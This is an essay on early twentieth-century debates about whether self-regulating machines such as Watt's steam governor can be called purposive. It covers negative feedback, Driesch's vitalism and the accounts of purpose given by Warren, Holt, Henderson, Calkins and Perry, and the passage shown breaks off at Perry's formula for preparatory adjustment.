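# Can a governor have a purpose? Feedback, anticipation and the early debate on teleology

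## What does a governor do, and why did it raise a question about purpose?

A governor is a device that senses the speed of an engine or wheel and adjusts the power supply to keep that speed near a set value. Christiaan Huygens devised one for windmills and water wheels in the seventeenth century, and James Watt adapted it to the steam engine in 1788. The American psychologist Howard C. Warren (1916), in *A study of purpose. III*, and the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry (1917), in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, later brought self-regulating devices into an argument about living things. Animals stay warm, fed and whole through changes that might upset them, and people often say that they act for the sake of those results. A governor also produces a steady result in changing conditions, and anyone can see how by watching its parts move. Either a governor is purposive, meaning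 directed at an end, and machinery is enough for purpose, or an account of purpose has to explain what the governor lacks.

### From the spinning balls to the valve

The speed of a steam engine depends on how much steam it gets and how much work it has to do, and both vary. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2025) describes one engine driving several looms. Attaching another loom slows the engine and every loom already running. A worker could open the steam valve when the engine ran too slowly and close it when it ran too fast, but he might not react fast enough, so Watt's governor adjusts the valve instead.

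A vertical spindle turns at a rate proportional to the speed of the engine. Two hinged arms hang from it, each carrying a heavy ball. When the spindle turns faster the balls swing outward and upward, and gravity pulls them back down, so that at each working speed the arms settle at one particular angle. The equation of motion that Weinberger uses gives this angle, once the arms have stopped swinging, as

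cos θ = g / (l n²ω²)

where θ is the angle between arm and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arm, ω the speed of the engine and n a constant that relates the engine's speed to the spindle's. A higher speed makes the right-hand side smaller, and a smaller cosine means a wider angle. The angle is therefore a measure of the speed, much as the height of mercury is a measure of temperature.

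The arms also control the engine's steam supply. They slide a sleeve along the spindle, and a linkage connects the sleeve to a throttle valve in the steam pipe. When the arms spread wider, the valve closes a little, less steam reaches the engine, and the engine slows. If the engine drops below its usual speed, the balls sink, the valve opens and more steam comes through. The balls only move the valve, while the boiler supplies the force that drives the engine.

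Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback. A departure from a set value causes a change that reduces the departure, and the feedback is called "negative" because the change is opposite in sign to the departure. In positive feedback, the change has the same sign and makes the departure grow. Gary Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the familiar example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, which is amplified again and becomes a howl.

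### Why the wheel settles at 96

Some invented figures show what negative feedback can and cannot do. Suppose that a governor has a set speed of 100 revolutions per minute (rpm), and that a new load would, with no governor, bring the wheel down by 20 rpm, to 80. Suppose also that the governor restores 4 rpm for each rpm of error, where the error is the gap between the set speed and the actual speed. Call the error e. The load takes away 20 and the governor gives back 4e, so once the wheel is steady

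e = 20 − 4e, and therefore e = 20 / (1 + 4) = 4.

The wheel settles at 96 rpm. The error of 4 rpm holds the valve open far enough to restore 16 of the lost 20 rpm. This kind of governor cannot bring the wheel all the way back to 100, because at 100 the error would be zero, the governor would add nothing, and the wheel would start to slow again. A stronger governor leaves a smaller error (one that restored 19 rpm for each rpm of error would leave an error of 1 rpm), but no finite strength brings it to zero.

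Real governors share this limitation. In the textbook solution, the engine's steady speed falls as the load rises, varying inversely with the square root of the load. Weinberger objects that the standard mathematics has therefore never supported popular accounts, including Cziko's, in which the speed stays constant. He calls the dependence fairly weak, so these accounts are not far off. But he also points out that a governor that held the speed constant could not work, because its arms would never move to change the amount of steam the valve lets in. Control systems that could hold a quantity exactly at a chosen value, as a car's cruise control does, came only in the 1920s, after Warren and Perry had written.

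Weinberger prefers to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to the demand for it. The engine runs at a steady speed only when the turning force from the steam equals the opposing force from the load, so a heavier load ends up drawing more steam. This description suggests a second possible purpose for the governor, besides the obvious one of keeping the speed steady.

Many things settle down after a disturbance, and nobody asks about their purposes. Perry's example is a candle flame, which returns to its shape after a gust of wind. On his analysis, the flame does nothing to counteract the gust; the gust stops, and the original causes go on operating as before. A governor differs because it acts while the disturbance is still there. The valve stays further open for as long as the extra loom is attached.

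Weinberger has a more awkward case, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If the tap is turned up, the water deepens and the pressure at the drain rises until the outflow equals the new inflow. The tub therefore offsets a disturbance that is still present. Formally this is negative feedback too, so he says that negative feedback does not distinguish the governor from simpler stable things. The governor might still differ by meeting a condition that Perry sets for organisms, that the disturbance releases a reserve of energy in the system that responds. A boiler under pressure is such a reserve, and the bathtub has none. This explains why a small movement of the governor's balls can control a large engine, though it is less clear whether it is enough to make the governor interesting.

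### Does the end come before the means?

Teleology is explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves or is directed at. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, as Ernst von Glasersfeld notes in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Long before that, Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer to the question "why?". We can explain a bronze statue by its bronze (the material cause), its shape (the formal cause), the sculptor's work (the efficient cause) or its purpose (the final cause). Aristotle's own example of a final cause is a man who walks for the sake of his health.

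The health comes after the walk, so if it explains the walk, something that has not happened yet seems to bring about something happening now. This is backward causation, and fear of it was a major reason scientists gave up final causes. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, called the belief that future events help to bring themselves about "a species of superstition".

The walker's case is easy to explain without a future cause. He walks because he already believes, from past experience, that walking is good for him. Von Glasersfeld makes the same point about a jogger, who acts on a present representation of a link between jogging and health, which she had before she set out. This account also covers failure. A man who dies on his walk was still walking for his health, even though the health he sought never came and so cannot have caused him to walk.

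A wheel has no beliefs, though, so this answer does not work for the governor. The order of events provides another. In the invented example, the wheel is running at 100 rpm when the load arrives. A heavy wheel cannot change speed at once, so we assume that in each short interval its speed moves one tenth of the way towards the speed at which the forces on it would balance. That balancing speed is 80 rpm plus whatever the governor is adding.

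| Interval | Speed at start | Error | Governor adds | Balancing speed | Speed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 98 |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 8 | 88 | 97 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 12 | 92 | 96.5 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 94 | 96.25 |
| 5 | 96.25 | 3.75 | 15 | 95 | 96.125 |

The governor does nothing in the first interval because the wheel has not yet slowed and the governor cannot detect the load in advance. After that, its contribution depends on the error at the start of each interval, so each row follows from the one above it. The calculation never uses 96, the speed the wheel is approaching, but it does use 100, which represents the length of the arms and the adjustment of the linkage that the maker fixed before the engine ran.

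Feedback is circular only in a diagram that leaves out time. People often call it circular because speed affects the valve and the valve affects speed. Cziko remarks that the float valve in a lavatory tank does in a sense close itself, since by opening it lets in the water that lifts the float. Weinberger's model of the governor includes time. The present speed sets the angle of the arms, the angle sets the steam, and the difference between the forces of steam and load sets the rate at which the speed is changing. That rate, over a short interval, gives the next speed. This version assumes that the arms settle at once, and his fuller version gives them a delay, but in neither does a later speed act on an earlier one.

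Whether the wheel reaches a steady speed depends on weights, delays and the strength of the correction, all of which are in place beforehand. The steady speed itself does not draw the wheel towards it. If the wheel in the example were so light that it jumped to the balancing speed in each interval, the same governor would send it from 100 to 80, then up to 160, and the swings would grow. Nineteenth-century engineers met a milder form of this problem as engines became faster. Governors of Watt's type tended to overcorrect, alternately opening and closing the valve, so that the engine ran unevenly.

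So the governor reaches its end, or comes near it, without backward causation. This answers one objection to talk of ends in nature, but it does not show that the governor has a purpose. The biologists of the time were mostly arguing about something else.

### Driesch, the mechanists and the ground between them

Vitalism is the view that a factor absent from lifeless matter directs living things. Its best-known defender around 1900 was Hans Driesch, a German embryologist who turned to philosophy. He published what he called a proof of vitalism in 1899, then set out the whole case in his University of Aberdeen lectures, *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (Driesch, 1908).

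Driesch said outright that a process can be both purposeful and purely mechanical, and that everything going on inside a working engine is both. Each movement obeys physics and chemistry, and it is purposeful only because of its place in the arrangement. He called this statical teleology and traced it back to the people who build and use machines. This raises the question of whether a purpose is intrinsic, belonging to the thing itself, or extrinsic, coming from its maker or user. But he denied that any arrangement of parts, however complicated, could explain a living thing. He thought organisms show a dynamical teleology, which no machine could produce.

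Driesch offered three proofs, two from the way organisms form and one from the way they act. The embryological argument drew on his experiments in the 1890s, when he separated the first two cells of sea-urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a whole, though smaller, larva. If the embryo were a machine whose parts were arranged to build a body, half of it should have built half a body. For the argument from action, he described a dog running straight for some place when a carriage crossed its path. The dog sped up, curved round the carriage and got there. Another dog, with an injured leg, changed the way it used the other three and got there too. In each case, the individual movements changed together in a way that fitted the new circumstances.

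To explain such cases, Driesch borrowed Aristotle's word entelechy for the non-mechanical factor that he thought directs an organism. He insisted that it was a basic natural agent, not a combination of others. It was not a form of energy or a chemical substance, and it had no location in space. Nor was it a mind, although he allowed himself to describe it by analogy with one. He did not mean that the future acts on the present. One heading in his book reads "No 'Causa Finalis'", and entelechy was supposed to act in the present. An argument against backward causation therefore does not refute vitalism, although the two ideas are easily confused.

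Driesch argued that because an embryo forms its organs correctly the first time, its entelechy must have something comparable to knowledge of an end it has never experienced and of the means to reach it. He admitted that nobody could understand such knowledge "in even the slightest degree", and that many readers gave up on vitalism at this point. Von Glasersfeld states the usual scientific objection to directive forces in general, which is that without a model of how such a force works, or a way to measure it, one can offer it as the answer to almost any question.

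The mechanists denied that there was anything for an entelechy to do. Auguste Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a history and critique of these debates, presents the physiologist Jacques Loeb and his student John B. Watson, the self-styled founder of behaviourism, as the reductive side. They held that behaviour should be understood through its smallest components, the separate responses to separate stimuli. The physiologist R. S. Lillie gave a milder version of mechanism in 1915, in passages that Perry quotes. Lillie wrote that when an animal's food runs short, it searches more and reacts more readily to anything edible, which improves its chances of getting back what it needs. He was willing to call such behaviour purposive, and he considered it the same sort of thing as a simple reflex.

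Some people understandably wanted neither position. Entelechy seemed to name the thing that needed explaining rather than explain it, while an inventory of reflexes seemed to leave out what Driesch had noticed in the dog, that it keeps the same destination even as its movements change. Nahas describes a "middle way" between vitalism and mechanism, and he counts Warren, Perry, the British scholar Leonard Hobhouse and the American psychologist Edwin Holt among those who kept purpose as a real feature of behaviour. They were hardly a school, and he concedes that the label fits some of their allies badly. William McDougall, for example, called himself an animist.

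In 1915 Holt imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other. Light on the spot makes the creature turn, so with only this reflex it swims in circles. With a second spot and fin that mirror the first pair, each turn that goes too far exposes the other spot and brings the creature back, so it swims towards the light. The second reflex works the same way as the first, and only their working together is new. Holt thought purpose lay in that organisation.

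None of this refutes Driesch. Holt's creature would not swim to the light if it were cut in half, and half a governor would not work either, so the sea-urchin larvae remain as puzzling as before. But if a few linked parts can hold a course against disturbance, then holding a course is no evidence of a vital force, even in the dog, and a person may call it purposive without believing in such a force. Warren argued for a similar position in 1916, using a regulator as his example.

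## How did Howard Warren argue that a regulator could be purposive without a vital force?

Howard Crosby Warren (1867–1934) was a professor of psychology at Princeton. His study of purpose ran in three consecutive issues of the *Journal of Philosophy, Psychology and Scientific Methods* in 1916, and it began with a complaint about both sides of the quarrel over vitalism. Neither the vitalists nor the mechanists, Warren (1916), in *A study of purpose*, objected, had given "an adequate account of the nature of purpose itself". He thought a closer look might reveal "a middle ground on which the two opposing parties could unite". (The quotations from Warren here all come through Nahas, who once calls him Edward by mistake.)

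The definition of "purpose" can decide in advance the dispute between vitalists and mechanists over embryos and dogs. If the word means the work of a non-physical agent, every animal that plainly has a purpose is evidence for vitalism, and a mechanist has to deny that animals have purposes at all. If it means only that a thing ends up somewhere in particular, a stone rolling downhill has a purpose, which is no argument against vitalism. Warren needed a meaning that did not assume either side's conclusion.

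### Purpose as anticipation

Warren thought Edwin Holt's account of purpose was too simple. According to Nahas, Warren decided that teleology also required anticipation. For Holt, a thing behaves purposively if what it does depends on some particular feature of its surroundings. He compared a creature with a single reflex to a rocket, which flies whichever way somebody pointed it. By contrast, his imaginary swimmer with paired reflexes moves in relation to the light. If it also had a reflex that responded to heat, it could approach a hot lamp without burning itself.

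A woman who puts on a coat before going out into the snow does so because she expects to be cold, not because she already is. Her expectation comes before the act, like the belief of Aristotle's walker. Holt's swimmer, by contrast, turns because light is already falling on one of its spots.

Defining purpose as anticipation helps someone looking for a middle ground because it leaves open what does the anticipating, whether a brain or something stranger. Driesch could have accepted the definition too, since he credited his entelechy with something like foreknowledge. The two sides would then disagree about the narrower question of whether a mechanism can anticipate anything.

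Warren went on to organisms in his second instalment, *A study of purpose. II purposive activity in organisms* (1916), and to nature at large in the third. Extending purpose beyond humans meant deciding which features of human purpose were inessential, since a frog, for example, presumably does not tell itself what it is about to do. Nahas groups Warren with the gradualists, who saw no fundamental difference between the purposive behaviour of a simple organism and the intelligent behaviour of a person. John Dewey, whom Nahas places at the far end of this tendency, wrote in 1939 that rational operations grow out of organic activities without being identical with them.

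Gradualism makes it easier to attribute purpose to animals, but harder to say where purpose ends. One quick way to reconcile purpose with mechanism is to find purpose in every mechanical process, and Perry examines an argument of this sort. Suppose causation is determination by a law rather than one thing pushing the next. A law of motion covers later moments as well as earlier ones, so one might say that every lawful process already has a reference to the future, and that purpose and mechanism are the same relation read in opposite directions.

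Perry's answer uses a falling body, which obeys

v = gt

where v is its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time for which it has been falling. With g at 9.8 metres per second per second, a stone that has fallen for two seconds is moving at 19.6 metres per second. It has that speed whether it goes on falling or hits the ground at that very instant. We can work backwards from a later speed to an earlier one, but only because we already know that the later speed depends on how long the stone has been falling. The stone's future plays no part in determining its speed.

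I think this is right, or at least it should worry anyone who wants a cheap reconciliation.

A definition of purpose that includes a falling stone fails to explain how purposive things differ from other things. Requiring anticipation at least excludes the stone, because nothing in the stone registers the ground before it lands.

### The wheel and its regulator

Warren brings in the governor in the third instalment, around page 61. Nahas reports that he stressed an analogy between anticipatory behaviour and a governor regulating the speed of a wheel. Warren took the case to indicate that "mechanistic processes may fall into the purposive type", and he added that nobody has to attribute "a resident entelechy to the regulator". Nahas quotes only these phrases, so the steps between them have to be reconstructed. The argument seems to run like this:

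1. A process is of the purposive type if it has the essential character of purpose, whatever produces it.
2. That essential character is anticipation.
3. A governor's regulation of a wheel is anticipatory, or resembles anticipation in the respect that matters.
4. The governor's parts and the steam account for everything it does, so there is no entelechy in it.
5. Therefore a process can be purposive with no entelechy in it.

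The fourth premise is the safest. In the invented example of the slowing wheel, the balls, the linkage and the valve explain every correction without an entelechy. The figures would come out wrong if an entelechy contributed anything, and there would be no reason to believe in one that didn't.

Holt offered an explanation of why people look for a vital force anyway. He called the older picture of causation the "bead theory", because it treats events as a string in which each state of a system brings about the next. Nahas explains that someone who holds this picture and sees a system behave as if it had an aim will look for a power inside the system that does the aiming. Holt preferred to describe how behaviour varies with something outside the system, as physicists describe a body's fall by relating its mass to the mass of the body that attracts it. We can describe the governor completely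 in this way, without mentioning a hidden power, by saying how the steam supply varies with the speed of the wheel.

The third premise is much less certain. Nahas objects that, from the standpoint of cybernetics, Warren failed to distinguish ordinary negative feedback from the anticipatory kind. How much this weakens Warren's argument depends on which conclusion he wanted.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

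The claim that mechanism does not exclude purpose is different from the claim that the governor in particular is purposive. Warren's "may fall into the purposive type" sounds more like the first claim, which is all that a middle ground between the parties requires. The second claim is stronger, and it depends on whether the third premise is true.

A single machine that anticipates would be enough to prove that a regulator can be purposive without a vital force. If the governor does not anticipate anything, Warren has lost his example, but the general claim could still be true, because some other machine might serve. A more promising example would be an engine whose valve opened when a worker walked up to attach another loom, before the wheel had slowed at all.

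Even if the governor has no purpose in any sense, the fourth premise alone supports the same conclusion as Holt's swimmer, that a system can hold steady against disturbance without an entelechy. But this conclusion is about regulation and doesn't depend on a definition of purpose.

Even if the whole argument worked, a vitalist would perhaps not have to give up very much. Driesch had already granted that engines have a purpose, which comes from their makers and users. Warren himself, as Nahas reads him, thought that self-regulating systems are purposive only in so far as somebody has given them a purpose. A vitalist could therefore agree that the regulator contains no entelechy and ask whether the engineer does. The engineer is a living thing, and the two sides had disagreed from the start about whether living things can have purposes without an entelechy.

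This reply leaves the vitalist with a weaker position than Driesch wanted, because he would have to say what Driesch's dog does that a regulator cannot. Driesch could answer that the dog recombines its movements in ways that no fixed arrangement of parts could provide for. A governor can only open or close one valve, so it is no evidence against that claim.

A strict mechanist might object from the other side that the word "purposive" adds nothing, since the balls and the valve explain everything the governor does. The best answer probably lies in Warren's phrase "the purposive type". A governor and a thermostat have hardly a part in common, so a list of each one's parts would not show what they share. The likeness is in how each one's action varies with its surroundings. Holt made a similar point about the organisation of reflexes. The likeness is real, whether or not "purposive" is the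 right name for it.

In Nahas's reading, writers like Warren wanted purposive behaviour to be real, but not so distinctive that it was cut off from the rest of nature, which would help the vitalists. A machine was a convenient example because nobody thought it was outside nature.

### Henderson and the fitness of the world

Lawrence J. Henderson, a Harvard biochemist, published the first reply to Warren in the same journal in 1916, a three-page note titled "Teleology in Cosmic Evolution". He had argued in *The Fitness of the Environment* (1913) that the physical world suits life remarkably well. Water takes a lot of heat to warm, which steadies the temperature of oceans and bodies, and ice floats, so lakes freeze from the top down. Henderson thought that the properties of water, carbon dioxide and the compounds of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen made them fitter for life than any alternative.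 He did not explain this by a vital force.

Henderson's example is a hard case for defining purpose as anticipation. Water had its useful properties long before anything was alive to use them, so in a sense the world was ready for life in advance, as the woman is ready for the snow once she has her coat on. Is this anticipation?

It does not seem to be, if Perry is right about what "for the sake of" requires. He says an event happens for the sake of a later one only if the prospect of the later event helps to determine it, so that a different prospect would have changed the earlier event. The woman passes this test because she would have left the coat on its hook if she had expected a warm day. To say the same of water, we would need some reason to think its properties would have been different if life had not been in prospect. It is not enough that they came first and turned out to be useful.

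Holt raised a different objection to Henderson's book. He said Henderson had gone through the elements, picked out those with an important part in life and then found them fit for life, and so had "slipped in the teleology, at the very outset". A coach who picks the tallest pupils for his team should not be surprised that the team is tall. Henderson replied that his statement took account of all the elements and that Holt had misread the scientific evidence. Holt answered in *On the Locus of Teleology* that he had never questioned the evidence, only what Henderson did with it.

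Henderson's defence is better than Holt allows, if Henderson really did compare all the elements first. Someone who measures every pupil in the school and finds three twice as tall as the rest has discovered that those three are unusually tall, but not that anyone made them tall so that they could play. Similarly, Henderson would still need an argument to get from the fitness of the elements to teleology.

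Henderson might have said that so many useful properties in a few substances could hardly be a coincidence. Perry's paper on tendency and adaptation does not name Henderson, but it has a general answer to reasoning of this kind. Perry borrows the philosopher G. H. Palmer's definition of chance as "planless concurrence", the meeting of two unrelated lines of causes. One of Palmer's examples is the storm that arose soon after the Spanish Armada sailed. Knowing all the causes of the storm, or all the causes of the sailing, would not be enough to explain the wreck. Perry points out that if there are coincidences at all, some of them will be remarkable. A remarkable one may have a purpose behind it, but to prove this we would need some further fact about how it came about.

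We can repeatedly test how the governor responds by attaching another loom and watching the valve open, then detaching it and watching the valve close. But nobody can remove the possibility of future life from the universe to see whether water changes. So even a reader who accepts that Warren's regulator is purposive has no reason yet to say the same of the cosmos.

A two-page note, *Purpose, chance, and other perplexing concepts* (1916), appeared in the same journal four issues after Henderson's. Judging by its title and date, it was Warren's answer to him.

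### Calkins and the purposing self

In *Purposing self versus potent soul*, the philosopher and psychologist Mary Whiton Calkins (1917) brought the discussion back from the cosmos to the person. In her other work, Calkins held that psychology should study the self, which she thought each of us experiences directly. She distinguished it from the soul of older philosophy, a substance that philosophers inferred from experience but that nobody experienced directly. Given that distinction, her title suggests that she wanted to keep attributing purpose to a self without bringing back a soul with mysterious powers.

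Warren's first premise is that we can separate the essential character of purpose from the person who has the purpose, and then look for it elsewhere, in a frog or a regulator. This would be a mistake if purposes belong to selves, as promises belong to the people who make them. A regulator would then have no purpose, however well it anticipated, because there would be nobody to have one. Warren could not answer this objection by pointing out that the regulator works without an entelechy, because the objection does not depend on one.

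Warren could ask in reply whether simpler animals have selves. If purpose requires a self, a frog without one has no purpose in leaping at a fly, which most people would find hard to believe. If the frog does have a self, someone needs to explain how we can tell. Calkins could accept selves in unlikely places more easily than most, since she was an idealist who held that everything real is mental. But for a psychologist who wanted to study purpose in animals by watching their behavior, anticipation must have seemed a more manageable requirement than a self.

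## How did Ralph Barton Perry separate correcting a disturbance from preparing for one?

Perry taught at Harvard alongside Holt and published his paper on tendency and adaptation in 1917, a year after Warren's study. Warren's argument depended on distinguishing a machine that anticipates a change from one that only reacts to it. Perry's paper does not mention Warren, but in it he worked out that distinction in detail, with formulas.

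Perry reached the distinction by elimination. In an earlier paper that year, he had provisionally defined a purposive action as one determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. He now considered a simpler definition, that purpose is the direction a process takes in time. People say that water tends to freeze, that a seedling tends to become a tree and that a man tends towards whatever he is aiming at. If "tends" means the same thing in all three cases, nothing distinguishes purpose from the direction of any other process.

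### A ball that stops rolling

One of Perry's examples is a moving body that slows down and comes to rest. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a ball rolls across a lawn at 10 metres per second and loses 2 metres per second every second. Its speed after t seconds is

v = 10 − 2t

so at the end of each second it is moving at 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally 0 metres per second. The 0 stands out. A ball at rest isn't moving slowly, it isn't moving at all, and so people pick out that moment and say that the ball was tending towards it. Perry agrees that rest is a new sort of state. But the rule that gives 0 after five seconds also gives 4 after three, and the ball no more slowed down for the sake of stopping than for the sake of rolling at 4 metres per second.

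He takes the same view of the second law of thermodynamics, under which the energy of the universe spreads out as heat until none of it can do work. People care about that final state because nothing could live in it, but it has no special part in bringing itself about. To count as a purpose, it would have to be at least part of the reason for each change of energy along the way.

Living things have tendencies too, and Perry's list includes nations that tend towards "a place in the sun". If growth is only getting bigger until maturity, he sees no more reason to attribute purpose to it than to a falling stone's acceleration. He goes on to argue, however, that growth involves more than this.

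Perry rejects the idea that purpose can be found in whatever helps or hinders a tendency, as sunshine helps a seedling and frost harms it. He discusses a definition of usefulness along these lines, referring to a 1914 article by W. H. Sheldon, and replies that the shape of the land helps a river to the sea in just the same way. Anyone who cares how things turn out will call the helpful cause favourable, and may then treat the cause itself as though it cared. Perry calls this the pathetic fallacy, the literary critics' name for giving human feelings to nature.

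### Running down and keeping going

A wound clock's spring slackens until it can't drive the hands, and the clock stays stopped. Perry says that such a clock tends to equilibrium. It would tend to *maintain* equilibrium only if it also had a device to tighten the spring whenever it slackened. A self-winding clock has such a device, and Perry says it resembles an organism in this respect.

Likewise, a ball at rest on the lawn does not tend to maintain its rest. If somebody kicks it, it will stop somewhere else. It would maintain its rest only if it had a further mechanism that stopped it whenever anything set it moving. Perry's test for such a mechanism is whether its action is "regularly complementary to varying disturbances". One recovery from one kick would prove little, so we would have to kick the ball gently and hard, from several sides, and find that its response changed to match.

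Perry's use of the word "equilibrium" shifts in meaning, and he does not remark on this. The clock that has run down is in equilibrium in the physicist's sense, since nothing further will happen to it. The self-winding clock keeps itself out of that condition, as does a warm animal on a cold night, which would cool to the temperature of the air if it stopped resisting. An organism maintains a normal state, often one that would soon disappear if left alone. Perry's other phrase, that an organism tends "to keep going", is perhaps better. He illustrates it with Leonard Hobhouse's description of the animal body as an arrangement for transforming energy. The body turns food and oxygen into movement, and some of the movement goes into getting more food.

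### Why the flame fails and the thermostat passes

Perry rejects the comparison of a living body to a candle flame, which writers of the time often cited as a lifeless thing that also keeps its form while its material changes. He objects that a flame disturbed by a gust recovers only once the gust has stopped, and he says the same of a whirlpool or a waterfall.

Perry reduces these cases to a simpler one. A body moves at a steady speed until a second body comes near and speeds it up. When the second body has gone, the first again moves at a steady speed, though it has done nothing to resist the disturbance. The comparison supports his point but is not quite exact, since the flame returns to its old shape, while the moving body usually keeps a new speed and recovers only the steadiness of its motion.

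A house with a furnace and a thermostat passes the test. When the temperature drifts from the setting, the thermostat releases what Perry calls "a mechanism of recovery", which counteracts the disturbance for as long as it lasts. The furnace burns longer if a window is open, and longer still if two are. If the furnace can hold the set temperature in the usual weather, Perry is willing to call the house "adapted" to its surroundings with respect to temperature. The governor of a steam engine passes for the same reason. People designed both devices, but he considers this accidental to how they work.

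Perry says the thermostat neutralises rises in temperature as well as falls, but a furnace cannot cool a house. On a hot afternoon the furnace is already off, so the thermostat can do nothing as the house gets warmer. The house returns to its set temperature after sunset only because the sun has gone, much as the flame straightens when the wind drops. This house therefore maintains its temperature against cold but only recovers from heat. Perry's distinction still holds, but one machine can pass his test for some disturbances and fail it for others.

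### Compensation, and what Perry took from Avenarius

Perry's general term for what the flame lacks is complementary adjustment, in which the response varies with the environment so that together they produce a result that follows a constant rule. The simplest kind is compensatory adjustment, in which a response cancels a disturbance after it has begun to alter the system. His examples include coughing to remove a crumb from the windpipe, breathing faster when working muscles give off too much carbon dioxide, the healing of wounds, the callus that forms on rubbed skin and the antibodies that resist an infection.

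The idea came from Richard Avenarius, a German philosopher who taught at Zürich. According to the encyclopedia entry *Avenarius, Richard (1843–1896)*, he founded empiriocriticism, a theory of knowledge that set philosophy the task of forming a "natural concept of the world" out of pure experience. Carstanjen, in *Richard Avenarius and His General Theory of Knowledge, Empiriocriticism*, had presented the theory in the British journal *Mind* in 1897, and Perry relied on a German book by the same writer and on another by Rudolf Eisler. Avenarius had a basic law of life, which Perry gives as

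f(R) + f(S) = 0

where R is the stimulus from outside and S stands for the energies and substances that make up the organism. The change that the stimulus brings about is f(R), and f(S) is the change that metabolism brings about. The two add up to zero, so the organism ends where it began. Hunger seems not to fit, because it starts inside the animal, but followers of this view counted such inner disturbances as indirect effects of the environment.

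Perry rewrites the law with the organism's state included:

O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

Here O₁ is the organism's initial state, Eₐ is the action of the environment and Oᵣ is the organism's response. If a hot room would raise a man's temperature from 37 to 38 degrees, and sweating takes one degree away, then 37 + 1 − 1 = 37. Perry also has a shorthand in which Roman numerals stand for what the environment does and Arabic numerals for what the organism does:

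I − 1 = 0, II − 2 = 0, III − 3 = 0

A disturbance of any size meets a response of the same size and the opposite sign, and nothing is left over.

Perry adds two conditions that the formula leaves out. One is that the organism has a reserve of energy, which the stimulus releases. A crumb in the windpipe weighs almost nothing, but the cough shakes the whole chest, so the response uses far more energy than the stimulus supplies. The formula still holds because it equates the effects of the disturbance and the response on the organism's state, and the cough clears the windpipe that the crumb blocked.

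The other condition is that the environment must act independently of the organism, just as the weather does not depend on the furnace. Perry allows that one could draw a wider boundary and treat organism and environment as a single system, but then nothing outside it would be left to adjust to. Adjustment therefore appears only when the smaller system is considered separately. Whether the weather varies independently of the furnace is still a question of fact, wherever anyone draws the line, so a sceptic who said that adjustment exists only in how someone has chosen to divide up the world seems to go too far.

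The governor does not quite fit Perry's formula, because the slowing wheel settled at 96 revolutions per minute and the formula requires 100. But the governor restores four fifths of whatever speed the load takes away, 16 of 20 revolutions per minute or 32 of 40. Its response is therefore regularly related to the disturbance, as Perry's test requires, even though the two never cancel exactly. The formula is better taken as an ideal that real regulators approach.

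### Growth as a moving target

A sapling doesn't return to the size it was in spring. Perry says that it is as though a growing thing had been out of balance from the start and were working towards a balance that it had never yet had. He calls this progressive adjustment: the response combines with whatever the environment happens to supply so as to bring the organism to the next state in an orderly series. In symbols,

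O₁ + E₁ + R₁ = O₂, O₂ + E₂ + R₂ = O₃, O₃ + E₃ + R₃ = O₄

and so on up to Oₙ, which is maturity. The O's are successive states of the organism, the E's are successive actions of the environment and the R's are the organism's responses. (R was the stimulus in Avenarius's law, and from here on it is the response.) At Oₙ the process ends or turns into the compensatory kind. Perry's numbers run like this:

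| Environment | Organism's response | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| I | +1 | 2 |
| III | 0 | 3 |
| V | −1 | 4 |
| II | +3 | 5 |

The series continues until the sum reaches 10, after which the organism switches to I − 1 = 0. The environment's contributions jump from I to III to V and back to II, while the sums rise by one at a time. When the environment supplies III, the organism adds nothing, and when it supplies V, the organism subtracts 1. An outsider could not predict the response from the environment alone, because when the environment supplies II, the growing organism adds 3 and the mature one subtracts 2.

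The letters and the numbers do not quite match, because the letters include the organism's present state in the sum and the numbers leave it out. In the letters, E₁ + R₁ is therefore only the growth from one state to the next, while in the numbers environment and response together make up the whole new state. Counting growth alone makes the two agree. If each step adds one unit, the same four environments give I + 0 = 1, III − 2 = 1, V − 4 = 1 and II − 1 = 1, and at maturity the sum falls to 0. Growth and maintenance then differ only in the amount of change that the response works to produce, which is one unit in the sapling and none in the grown tree.

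A cold house that is warming up does not grow in this sense. A new house at 12 degrees, with its thermostat set to 20, reaches a temperature it has never had and stays there. But the thermostat does not regulate the temperatures in between, so on a colder day the house warms more slowly and nothing in the system compensates. Perry's organism compensates at every step, so it reaches each state in its turn whether the environment is favourable or harsh. Real saplings may be less orderly, since a tree puts on less wood in a dry year.

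Perry finds progressive adjustment in feeding as well. A shortage of food sets the animal searching, and the search as a whole is compensatory because it restores a balance. But when the animal meets food, it combines with the food, one mouthful after another, until it is no longer hungry, rather than trying to get rid of it as a cough gets rid of a crumb.

### The bird that leaves before winter

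In all these examples the response begins only when something has already gone wrong, or when some growth or feeding remains to be done. Much animal behaviour starts earlier. Perry takes his examples of this from R. S. Lillie's 1915 article *What is Purposive and Intelligent Behavior from the Physiological Point of View?*. In the passages Perry quotes, Lillie described how animals in temperate countries prepare for winter. Frogs hibernate, many birds fly south, squirrels store food, and various insects make cocoons or burrows. Lillie called these protective reactions to a regularly recurring situation, a long spell of cold and scarcity. He was struck that only a part of the situation sets them off, and "often a quite inconspicuous part".

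Lillie treated the bird's departure before the frost as one more way of maintaining equilibrium. Perry points out that the bird's equilibrium is never disturbed, because the bird has gone by the time the frost arrives and has nothing to offset. He calls this preparatory adjustment, though anticipatory adjustment is now the more usual name. It is a response to a sign of a coming disturbance, and it begins before the disturbance has altered the system.

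His formula for it sets one whole series against another:

(E₁ … Eₙ) − (R₁ … Rₙ) = 0

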